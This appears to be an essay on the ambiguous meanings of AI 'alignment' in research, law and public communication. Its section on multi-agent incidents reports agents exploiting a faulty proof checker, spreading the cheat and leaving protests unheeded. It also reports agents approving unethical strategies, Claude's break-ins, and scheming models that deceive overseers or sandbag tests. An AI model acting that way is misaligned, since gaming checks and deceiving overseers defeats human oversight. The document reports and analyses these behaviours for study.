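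The second was poor coordination. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and left those agents out of later messages. In a software run, one coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second coder had written a more balanced program, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

More communication might not have helped the consultants, because the agents with concerns had already spoken up. OpenAI's testers had been in a similar position. In both cases, whoever produced the final result needed to give the warning more weight.

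The study also shows that a team can be aligned in the managers' sense but not in the AI researchers' sense. Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancy teams of 3 to 16 agents, with different roles and lines of communication, and told some of the agents to ignore ethics. The teams that no other team beat on both business and ethics scores often consisted entirely of agents with ordinary instructions or entirely of agents told to ignore ethics. Agents with the same aims worked together more efficiently, whatever those aims were. A manager would call both kinds of team well aligned, though the second would alarm an AI researcher.

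The teams' structure made little difference to the gap, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by reorganising teams. However, the researchers did not test giving an ethics reviewer the power to block a proposal.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn bad habits from one another. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems and shared every successful submission in a common library. Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472* that one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Others copied the exploit from the library and later recommended it in messages. Some were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. The agents had solved 37 problems honestly, and tbreak reports that they used the exploit to get the other 34 accepted in 27 minutes.

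Of the 100 agents, 14 per cent cheated (The Next Web, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*). About 24 per cent protested by checking the false proofs, warning others, refusing to take part and filing complaints. But they could not stop the cheats, and nobody was actively monitoring the complaints. The faulty checker accepted something other than what the researchers meant, which is a specification failure. The unmonitored complaints are an organisational failure, because the agents had reported the problem through the channel that people gave them.

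The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, which was meant to help the agents learn from one another, so the trick spread and some agents learned to cheat. According to The Next Web, agents that looked there for good techniques found false proofs instead.

In a group like this, if one agent cheats, the others can copy it. If each of 100 agents independently has a 2 per cent chance of finding and using such a trick, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A developer who tested the agents separately would see them behave well nearly every time, and could badly underestimate the risk of running them together.

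The 14 per cent is a share of the whole group, which, according to tbreak, included agents unaware of the trick. Some of the others may have had no problems left to cheat on. Knowing why so many agents objected would be useful, since a developer might be able to encourage such objections.

Good conduct in each agent therefore does not guarantee good conduct in the group. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation likewise writes that safety properties "often fail to compose from individual agents to groups". The qualifier "often" is warranted because better training of the individual model nearly closed the gap in two of Shen and colleagues' three settings.

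### Does organisation theory carry over?

People have long experience of organisations that do harm even though their members are individually decent, so developers might learn from research on firms. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) argues that they should. In a firm, management sets the goals, contracts shape the incentives and directors provide oversight. For a group of AI agents, the paper suggests, the user or provider sets the goals, a reward function supplies the incentives and the platform's operator is responsible for oversight.

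Xian and colleagues also borrow the idea of fit. The parts of an organisation should suit one another, and the whole should suit its surroundings, which is close to what Henderson and Venkatraman wanted from strategic alignment. They count an organising principle *H* as "constructive" if it improves average performance over a baseline *H*₀:

E[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > E[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)]

Here *S* is the group of agents and *R* is the measure of performance. The result depends on the choice of *R*, so dividing the consultancy work among Opus 4.1 agents was constructive if *R* is business value and the opposite if *R* is ethics. Kerr's warning about rewarding one thing while hoping for another applies too, because a developer who measures only the business result will choose the team that behaves less ethically.

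Some of what managers know seems to transfer well. Specialists lose sight of the overall purpose, reviewers approve work too readily, and whistleblowers need somebody who will listen. Coordination also gets harder as a group grows. Three agents can form 3 pairs, but 16 can form 120, and a message can get lost between any pair.

Other lessons depend on traits that AI agents may not share with people. Xian and colleagues note that agents don't reliably stay in their assigned roles during long exchanges, so a developer can't assume that an agent assigned to criticise will keep doing so. A firm that asks a second employee to check the first also expects the two to make different mistakes. Two agents may be copies of one model, and Anderson warns that misalignment might be correlated between copies. In that case, a second agent adds much less protection than a second person would.

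Speed is another difference. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of its most advanced models, notes that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. A manager who read the complaints box once a day would be attentive by most companies' standards, but DeepMind's agents got through the remaining 34 problems in less than half an hour. For a group like that, an automatic rule that stops the work when several agents report the same fault would probably help more than a better manager.

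## What the ambiguity costs law, policy and public communication

Suppose a minister says, "We need alignment on AI." Colleagues could understand this in three ways, each with its own remedy.

| What the minister may mean | Example of the problem | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments should agree | Two countries would both ban a dangerous use of AI, but neither will go first | Negotiation, and a way to check that both sides comply |
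| Rules should be consistent | A company must report the same accident to two regulators on different forms | Lawyers compare the rules and change one of them |
| AI systems should pursue the intended goals | A support bot closes tickets without solving problems | Engineers change the training and test the result |

A business audience might hear a fourth meaning, that a company's AI projects should fit its strategy. If the minister gets funding for "alignment", diplomats, lawyers and engineers could all reasonably apply for it. If every government at a summit signed the same declaration, they would achieve the first kind of alignment without changing what any AI system does.

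People who read a law or a company's announcement usually can't ask what "alignment" means in it, as a colleague could in conversation, so the ambiguity could do more harm there. Researchers have thoroughly documented the ambiguity, but they have mostly argued about its harms and seldom measured them.

### What an auditor should test

The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" and to evaluating models with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Jha and colleagues object that this wording doesn't help anyone choose a test. An auditor might look for demographic bias by comparing a model's decisions on loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, but would need a sealed network and quite different skills to find out whether the model could copy itself to other computers. The Act's discussion of audits does not distinguish between these aims,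 so officials who demand an "alignment audit" have no principled way to say which they want.

This is an argument about what could go wrong, and Jha and colleagues do not describe an audit that tested the wrong thing. Much of the missing detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The chapter uses "align" and "misalignment" in several ways:

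| Passage | What should match what | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports on security measures | The measures and international standards | Consistency between rules |
| List of a model's possible tendencies | The model and "human intent" | Control of a system's goals |
| The same list | The model and "human values", such as respect for fundamental rights | Control of a system's goals, or its fit with society |
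| Description of "loss of control" | The model and "human intent or values" | Either of these |

The experts who drafted the Code also wanted its measures to be in alignment with EU values, by which they meant consistent with EU law. A hurried reader could confuse this with a model's alignment with human values.

However, the Code separates most of the problems that Jha and colleagues fear auditors will mix up. It lists discriminatory bias, unreliability, and "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems" as tendencies separate from misalignment, and it lists self-replication as a capability. It covers failures among a company's staff under other headings, such as who is responsible for each risk and whether employees feel able to raise concerns. An auditor who follows the Code therefore has a fairly specific list to test.

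The Code also makes "human intent" easier to test by requiring companies to file a specification of how they intend a model to behave. The specification must include the model's principles, how the model should rank conflicting instructions, and the topics it should refuse to help with. An auditor can compare the model with this document, a check that software engineers would call verification. If the support-bot company specifies that the bot should "solve customers' problems", an auditor can show that it only closes tickets. If the company specifies that the bot should "close tickets", the bot passes, and the auditor can object only under the vaguer heading of human values. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so an auditor who chose the wrong test could waste a month.

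Labels matter less in the Code's rules on reporting accidents. Anthropic changed its description of Claude's break-ins twice in six weeks, and a regulator who had acted on the first would have focused on the test environment and overlooked the model's recklessness. Under the Code, a company first reports the facts, including the harm and the chain of events, and can add its analysis of the cause later. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The analysis has to cover both the model's outputs and whatever contributed to them, including failed safeguards, so the company doesn't have to decide whether the accident was an alignment failure.

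American legislators have used "loss of control", a term the Code also contains, in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The Code describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, with misalignment as one possible cause. This is easier to test than misalignment, because an evaluator can try to shut the model down. But Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* warns that policymakers still have no shared understanding of what the term means in practice, so two legislatures that both write it into law may be regulating different things. Replacing "alignment" with another phrase is therefore not enough to make their rules consistent.

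### Three aims that can conflict

Jha and colleagues think the ambiguity also hides disagreements among researchers. They distinguish three concepts of AI alignment:

| Concept | What researchers want to align | When it is misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Task Reliability** | The behaviour of a system on particular tasks | It does the task less well than it could |
| **Social Judiciousness** | A system together with the setting in which people use it | It creates or worsens undesirable social trends |
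| **Takeover Avoidance** | What a very advanced AI is optimising for | It optimises for undesirable effects in the world |

A support bot that misreads an invoice is misaligned in the first sense but not in the third. Facebook's engagement ranking may have done its task reliably but failed socially.

Jha and colleagues argue that progress on one of these three subjects can set back another. For instance, reducing a model's tendency to invent facts makes it more reliable and limits the spread of misinformation. But a model that is better informed about its own situation may also be better at deceiving its overseers or deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Someone who fears an AI takeover might therefore want extra safeguards before the improvement is made.

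Training a model not to write anything objectionable in its reasoning has a similar drawback. Users see fewer offensive remarks, but the model may learn to hide its intentions. Jha and colleagues cite work by OpenAI researchers as evidence of this danger. They leave the first trade-off to future experiments, which should measure how much reducing invented facts increases the abilities a scheming model would need.

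They also separate "positive" alignment, which means having the properties people want, from "negative" alignment, which means lacking the properties people don't want. They write the two as formulas. Let *D*(*a*) mean that the system does *a*, and *W*(*a*) that its developers want it to do *a*:

positive: *D*(*a*) → *W*(*a*)

negative: not *W*(*a*) → not *D*(*a*)

The two formulas are logically equivalent, and Jha and colleagues conclude that the difference is practical. Developers can test whether a system performs a fixed task, but they can't list every possible mistake. The formulas understate the difference, because a bot that never did anything would satisfy both, although nobody would say it did what its developers wanted. Doing what they wanted would require a third formula, *W*(*a*) → *D*(*a*), which is not equivalent to the other two.

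Suppose customers ask 100 questions. Bot A answers 90 correctly and invents answers to the other 10. Bot B answers 60 correctly and declines the rest. A researcher who measures completed tasks would call A better aligned because it does more of what its developers want. One who worries about misinformation would probably choose B because it does nothing they don't want. Jha and colleagues give a real example of such a mixed result. In one of OpenAI's tests, its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini invented facts about people more often than GPT-4.5 did. But the models differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot establish that training for harder tasks caused the problem.

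They consider the objection that a single broad concept of alignment could contain all three aims, and reply that no ideal can unify them if the same change advances one and sets back another. But a broad concept can cover aims that conflict. A drug can help a patient's heart and harm their kidneys, yet "health" covers both organs. Yudkowsky's definition of alignment, which is about producing good outcomes in the real world, could cover all three aims in the same way. It still wouldn't tell anyone which aim to put first, just as a doctor who hears only that a drug affects "health" can't decide whether to prescribe it.

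Another objection is that the aims mostly support one another, even if they sometimes conflict. Jha and colleagues agree that some work suits more than one aim. Filtering training data may help with both Social Judiciousness and Takeover Avoidance without reducing Task Reliability much, and outside evaluations may also be valuable from several points of view. But they answer that evaluations vary widely, so one that satisfies a person worried about bias may be useless to a person worried about takeover. They also say they have found no published argument that the aims broadly agree. Nobody in this dispute has counted how often the aims conflict. The ambiguity wastes some time in seminars if conflicts are rare, but if they are common, funders who support "alignment" may be paying two groups whose work undermines each other's.

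Jha and colleagues show how the ambiguity could distort priorities, but they don't show that it has. To readers who might want data first, they reply, fairly, that researchers have to separate the concepts before they can measure a conflict between them.

### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

The best numbers come from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of two communities that both claim to work on alignment. Safety researchers concentrate on controlling advanced systems, and ethics researchers on present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers together, because a citation can mean many things, though Jha and colleagues describe the results as citation data.

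The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. A paper counted as "pure" if it contained keywords from only one of these fields and "mixed" if it contained keywords from both. Only 9.5 per cent were mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category.

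That figure probably exaggerates the separation. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors were classified partly on the same evidence. In the same data, 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller add that the link between the fields depends on a small number of people. They checked this by comparing the real network with one whose author labels they had shuffled at random.

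| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs linked by at most five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows hardly differ between the networks. A few prolific authors connect most of the network however people are labelled, so these rows mainly reflect how researchers collaborate. The last row is better evidence of a gap, though a moderate one, because safety and ethics researchers are harder to connect than chance would predict.

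The study does not show that the word "alignment" caused the gap. The communities also differ in their methods, conferences and funding. A precise vocabulary would not stop some ethics researchers from objecting that talk of extinction distracts from people whom AI is already harming, or some engineers from objecting that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system.

Roytburg and Miller suspect that the split has spread to policy, with some official reports covering technical control and others fairness. The Code of Practice only partly supports this. It covers both subjects, but it requires companies to always assess four risks, including loss of control, and lists discrimination as an example to consider when they look for further risks.

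The two papers recommend nearly opposite remedies. Roytburg and Miller want joint conference sessions, mixed review panels and shared tests, such as one that requires a model to both resist misuse and treat groups fairly. Jha and colleagues call unification premature and want conferences to create separate categories with expert reviewers for each. Separate reviewers would presumably judge papers more competently, but authors would have less reason to write for the other field. A conference with separate reviewers could limit that damage by still running the shared tests.

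### Does the word make AI look safer than it is?

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher and one of the authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026) that the confusion consistently makes matters look better than they are. He describes five mistakes:

- **Treating alignment as proof of alignment.** When a company says that its model is aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to its staff. Krueger calls the difficulty of finding out whether they are right the "assurance problem", and thinks it may be harder than alignment itself.
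- **Treating alignment as all or nothing.** Every current model sometimes misbehaves, so the useful question is how much misbehaviour is acceptable.
- **Confusing obedience with shared values.** A translation app only has to translate when asked. An AI system that acts on its own initiative, with powers that people may be unable to take back, would need to understand its users' values far better.
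- **Assuming that current methods will keep working.** A superintelligent AI might deceive its overseers, or other AI systems might have built it in an unfamiliar way.
- **Assuming that alignment is enough.** An AI system could be perfectly aligned with a company that cares only about profit, or with people planning a coup.

Claude's break-ins are a good example of the first mistake, since Anthropic at first relied too much on the model's written reasoning.

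Krueger does not measure what readers believe, and the pattern he describes fits the word "aligned" better than "misaligned". Listeners who hear social media feeds or a bot that misread an invoice called "misaligned" may imagine a machine with hostile plans, so the confusion makes matters look worse. A third possibility is that people dismiss the subject altogether. Christiano warned in 2022 that annoyance with over-cautious chatbots could discredit alignment research in this way.

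*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that the ambiguity serves the people who use it. The paper coins the word "glosslighting", from "gloss" or "glossary" and "gaslighting", for using a familiar word in a technical sense while still suggesting its everyday meaning. A speaker who is challenged can then retreat to the technical sense. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI and humanity to the public, but to engineers it may mean only that a model scores well with a reward model. A company can therefore benefit from the public meaning when it announces an "aligned" model and defend itself with the technical one if criticized.

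LaCroix and colleagues count the practice as glosslighting even if the speaker doesn't intend to mislead anyone, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward the people who cause it. They compare this to political phrases such as "inner city", which people may repeat without knowing what they signal to others.

LaCroix and colleagues answer several objections. The first is that sciences often borrow everyday words and gradually make them exact, which seems harmless. They reply that some borrowed words have done great damage, as when people applied Darwin's "fitness" to society, and that glosslighters never give up the old meaning because they profit from both. The second is that metaphors can help researchers. Psychologists' ideas about reward and learning inspired computer algorithms, which later helped neuroscientists explain the brain's dopamine signals. But those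 metaphors circulated mostly among experts who knew their limits, whereas journalists, investors and legislators now read about AI too. The third is that a paper may put the word in quotation marks or explain it in a footnote. LaCroix and colleagues think this is not enough when outsiders will predictably miss the warning.

A harder objection is that the definition is too broad. Physicists give "work" and "force" technical senses that students regularly confuse with the everyday ones, but nobody accuses physicists of manipulation. The difference must be that somebody gains from the misunderstanding and somebody else loses, so critics should show this for each word. For "alignment", LaCroix and colleagues show that the two meanings exist and that companies have a motive to exploit the difference. They cite a study by Tully, Longoni and Appel which found that people who know less about AI are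 more receptive to it. That suggests mystery may help to sell AI, but the study examined people's knowledge of AI, not the effect of the word "alignment".

Neither Krueger nor LaCroix and colleagues tested what the public thinks the word means. Researchers could do so fairly easily by telling one group that "the model is aligned" and another that "the model followed its developer's instructions in most tests", then asking both groups whether they would let the model manage their savings. If the first group trusted the model more, that would be direct evidence of the problem LaCroix and colleagues describe. If the first group trusted it less, perhaps because "aligned" now suggests censorship to them, the word would be a poor choice for companies describing their models.

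### What a loose word is good for

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer gave the best-known explanation of how people can work together without agreeing on what they are doing. In 1989 they described the early years of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its scientists wanted evidence about evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife, and trappers wanted money, but all of them could contribute to the same collection of animals. Star and Griesemer called the collection a "boundary object", meaning something flexible enough to suit each group but stable enough for all of them to recognise.

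The ambiguity of "alignment" may help people agree on laws. An engineer worried about takeover, a lawyer worried about discrimination and a company worried about unhappy customers can all support a law on alignment, although they would disagree about a more exact one. Legislators might have found it harder to agree on the AI Act if it had specified whose intent a model should follow.

The museum combined this flexibility with strict instructions to collectors for preserving animals and recording where they had found them. A trapper didn't have to care about evolution, but had to fill in the label correctly. The comparison therefore supports using a loose word for the shared goal and exact rules wherever one group has to use another's work. The Code of Practice roughly fits this pattern, with "human intent" as the loose term and the specification that each company files as the equivalent of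 the label.

Another defence comes from everyday conversation. In Making Science Public's *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* (2026), the linguist Brigitte Nerlich returns to a 2001 article she wrote with David Clarke, which LaCroix and colleagues cite. Nerlich and Clarke had argued that listeners don't always need to settle on one meaning as fast as possible, since people use double meanings to joke and form friendships. For example, Nerlich once told workers about to remove her office door that she would take her clothes off first, meaning the coat hanging on it, and the story amused people on her corridor. She now accepts that this works when the people talking are roughly equal, but when a company addresses the public, the company gets most of the benefit.

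A second post, *Polysemy, safety and epistemic risks in AI discourse* (Making Science Public, 2026), discusses a different danger, which Shira Gur-Arieh, Angelina Wang and Sina Fazelpour call "ambiguity collapse". It occurs when a language model picks one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally work out what they mean. An official who asked a chatbot to explain "alignment with human intent" might get a clear answer without learning that the phrase's meaning is open to discussion.

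### Qualified terms, new names and what became of earlier ones

One way to reduce the confusion is to keep the word and define it. *What is AI alignment?* (Jones, 2024), an article for students on an AI safety course, limits the term to making AI systems try to do what their creators intend. It gives other problems their own names, such as "competence", "governance" and "moral philosophy" (deciding what people should intend). The article also quotes ten other definitions, which lead to different conclusions about a simple case.

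| Source of the definition | What alignment requires | Is a bot that misreads an invoice aligned? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paul Christiano | The AI tries to do what its operator wants | Yes |
| Jan Leike | The AI does the intended task as well as it could | No, if it could have read the invoice correctly |
| Ryan Greenblatt, in a specific context | The model isn't scheming | Yes |
| IBM | The model is as helpful, safe and reliable as possible | Probably not |

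Even with definitions, some failures are hard to classify. Jones points out that when an attacker hides instructions in a web page and a model follows them, the failure is one of security, alignment and governance at once. Observers also often can't tell whether a model failed at a task because it lacked the ability or because it was pursuing a different goal.

Jha and colleagues recommend adding a qualifier to "alignment". Researchers who study whether today's models have desirable preferences could call their subject "preference alignment". Others could then accept their results without accepting that the work makes an AI takeover less likely. But a qualifier helps only if people keep using it. MIRI dropped "value" from "value alignment", and most people who mean "intent alignment" just say "alignment".

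LaCroix and colleagues would rather replace the word, at least when researchers speak to outsiders. They suggest describing "how closely the model's output distribution matches developer or user preferences". This removes the suggestion of moral harmony, but "developer or user" leaves open whose preferences count, which is one of the main things a listener needs to know. They add that a simpler option is to call the problem a software bug or a design defect. That would suit badly written instructions like Grok's. It would suit the password-reset bot less well, because its engineers would find no faulty line in the code, and it would be plainly wrong to call a conflict of interest a bug.

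Earlier attempts to rename parts of the field have had mixed results. Krueger recounts several in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, and Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) describes an older one.

| Name | Why people chose it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex information processing, 1956 | Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred it to "artificial intelligence" | The more exciting name won |
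| AI safety, around 2015 | It made worries about extinction more respectable by including problems such as car crashes | Researchers with no interest in extinction adopted it too |
| Long-term safety | It separated extinction from present problems | It implied that the danger was far off |
| AI existential safety | It reversed the broadening of "AI safety" | People now often shorten it to "AI safety" |
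| AI security | It avoided a term that the Trump administration and some technology companies had associated with "wokeness" | Some organisations have adopted it |

Krueger says "AI alignment" also lost its original meaning after GPT-3 brought the term into general use among AI researchers. A researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

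Names seem to lose precision partly because they succeed. Once a term attracts money or respect, people working on related problems have a reason to use it. A dull name might resist this, but it would also attract less support. LaCroix and colleagues note that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to win funding for a summer workshop. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, quoted on Language Log, thinks people would believe far fewer myths about the field if it had adopted Newell and Simon's name, which is plausible but impossible to check.

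Appeals to use plainer words have had little effect either. In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND, thereby assuming what they were supposed to demonstrate. He suggested calling such a part G0034 and seeing whether anyone was persuaded that it understood something. LaCroix and colleagues are making much the same complaint fifty years later.

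Requiring companies to disclose details may therefore work better than introducing a new name. Legislators can't control which words the public uses, but they can require a company that advertises an "aligned" model to publish the specification it used, the tests it ran and how often the model failed. For example, a buyer who read that a support bot had closed 100 tickets but solved only 40 problems would know what was wrong with it, whatever the company meant by "aligned".
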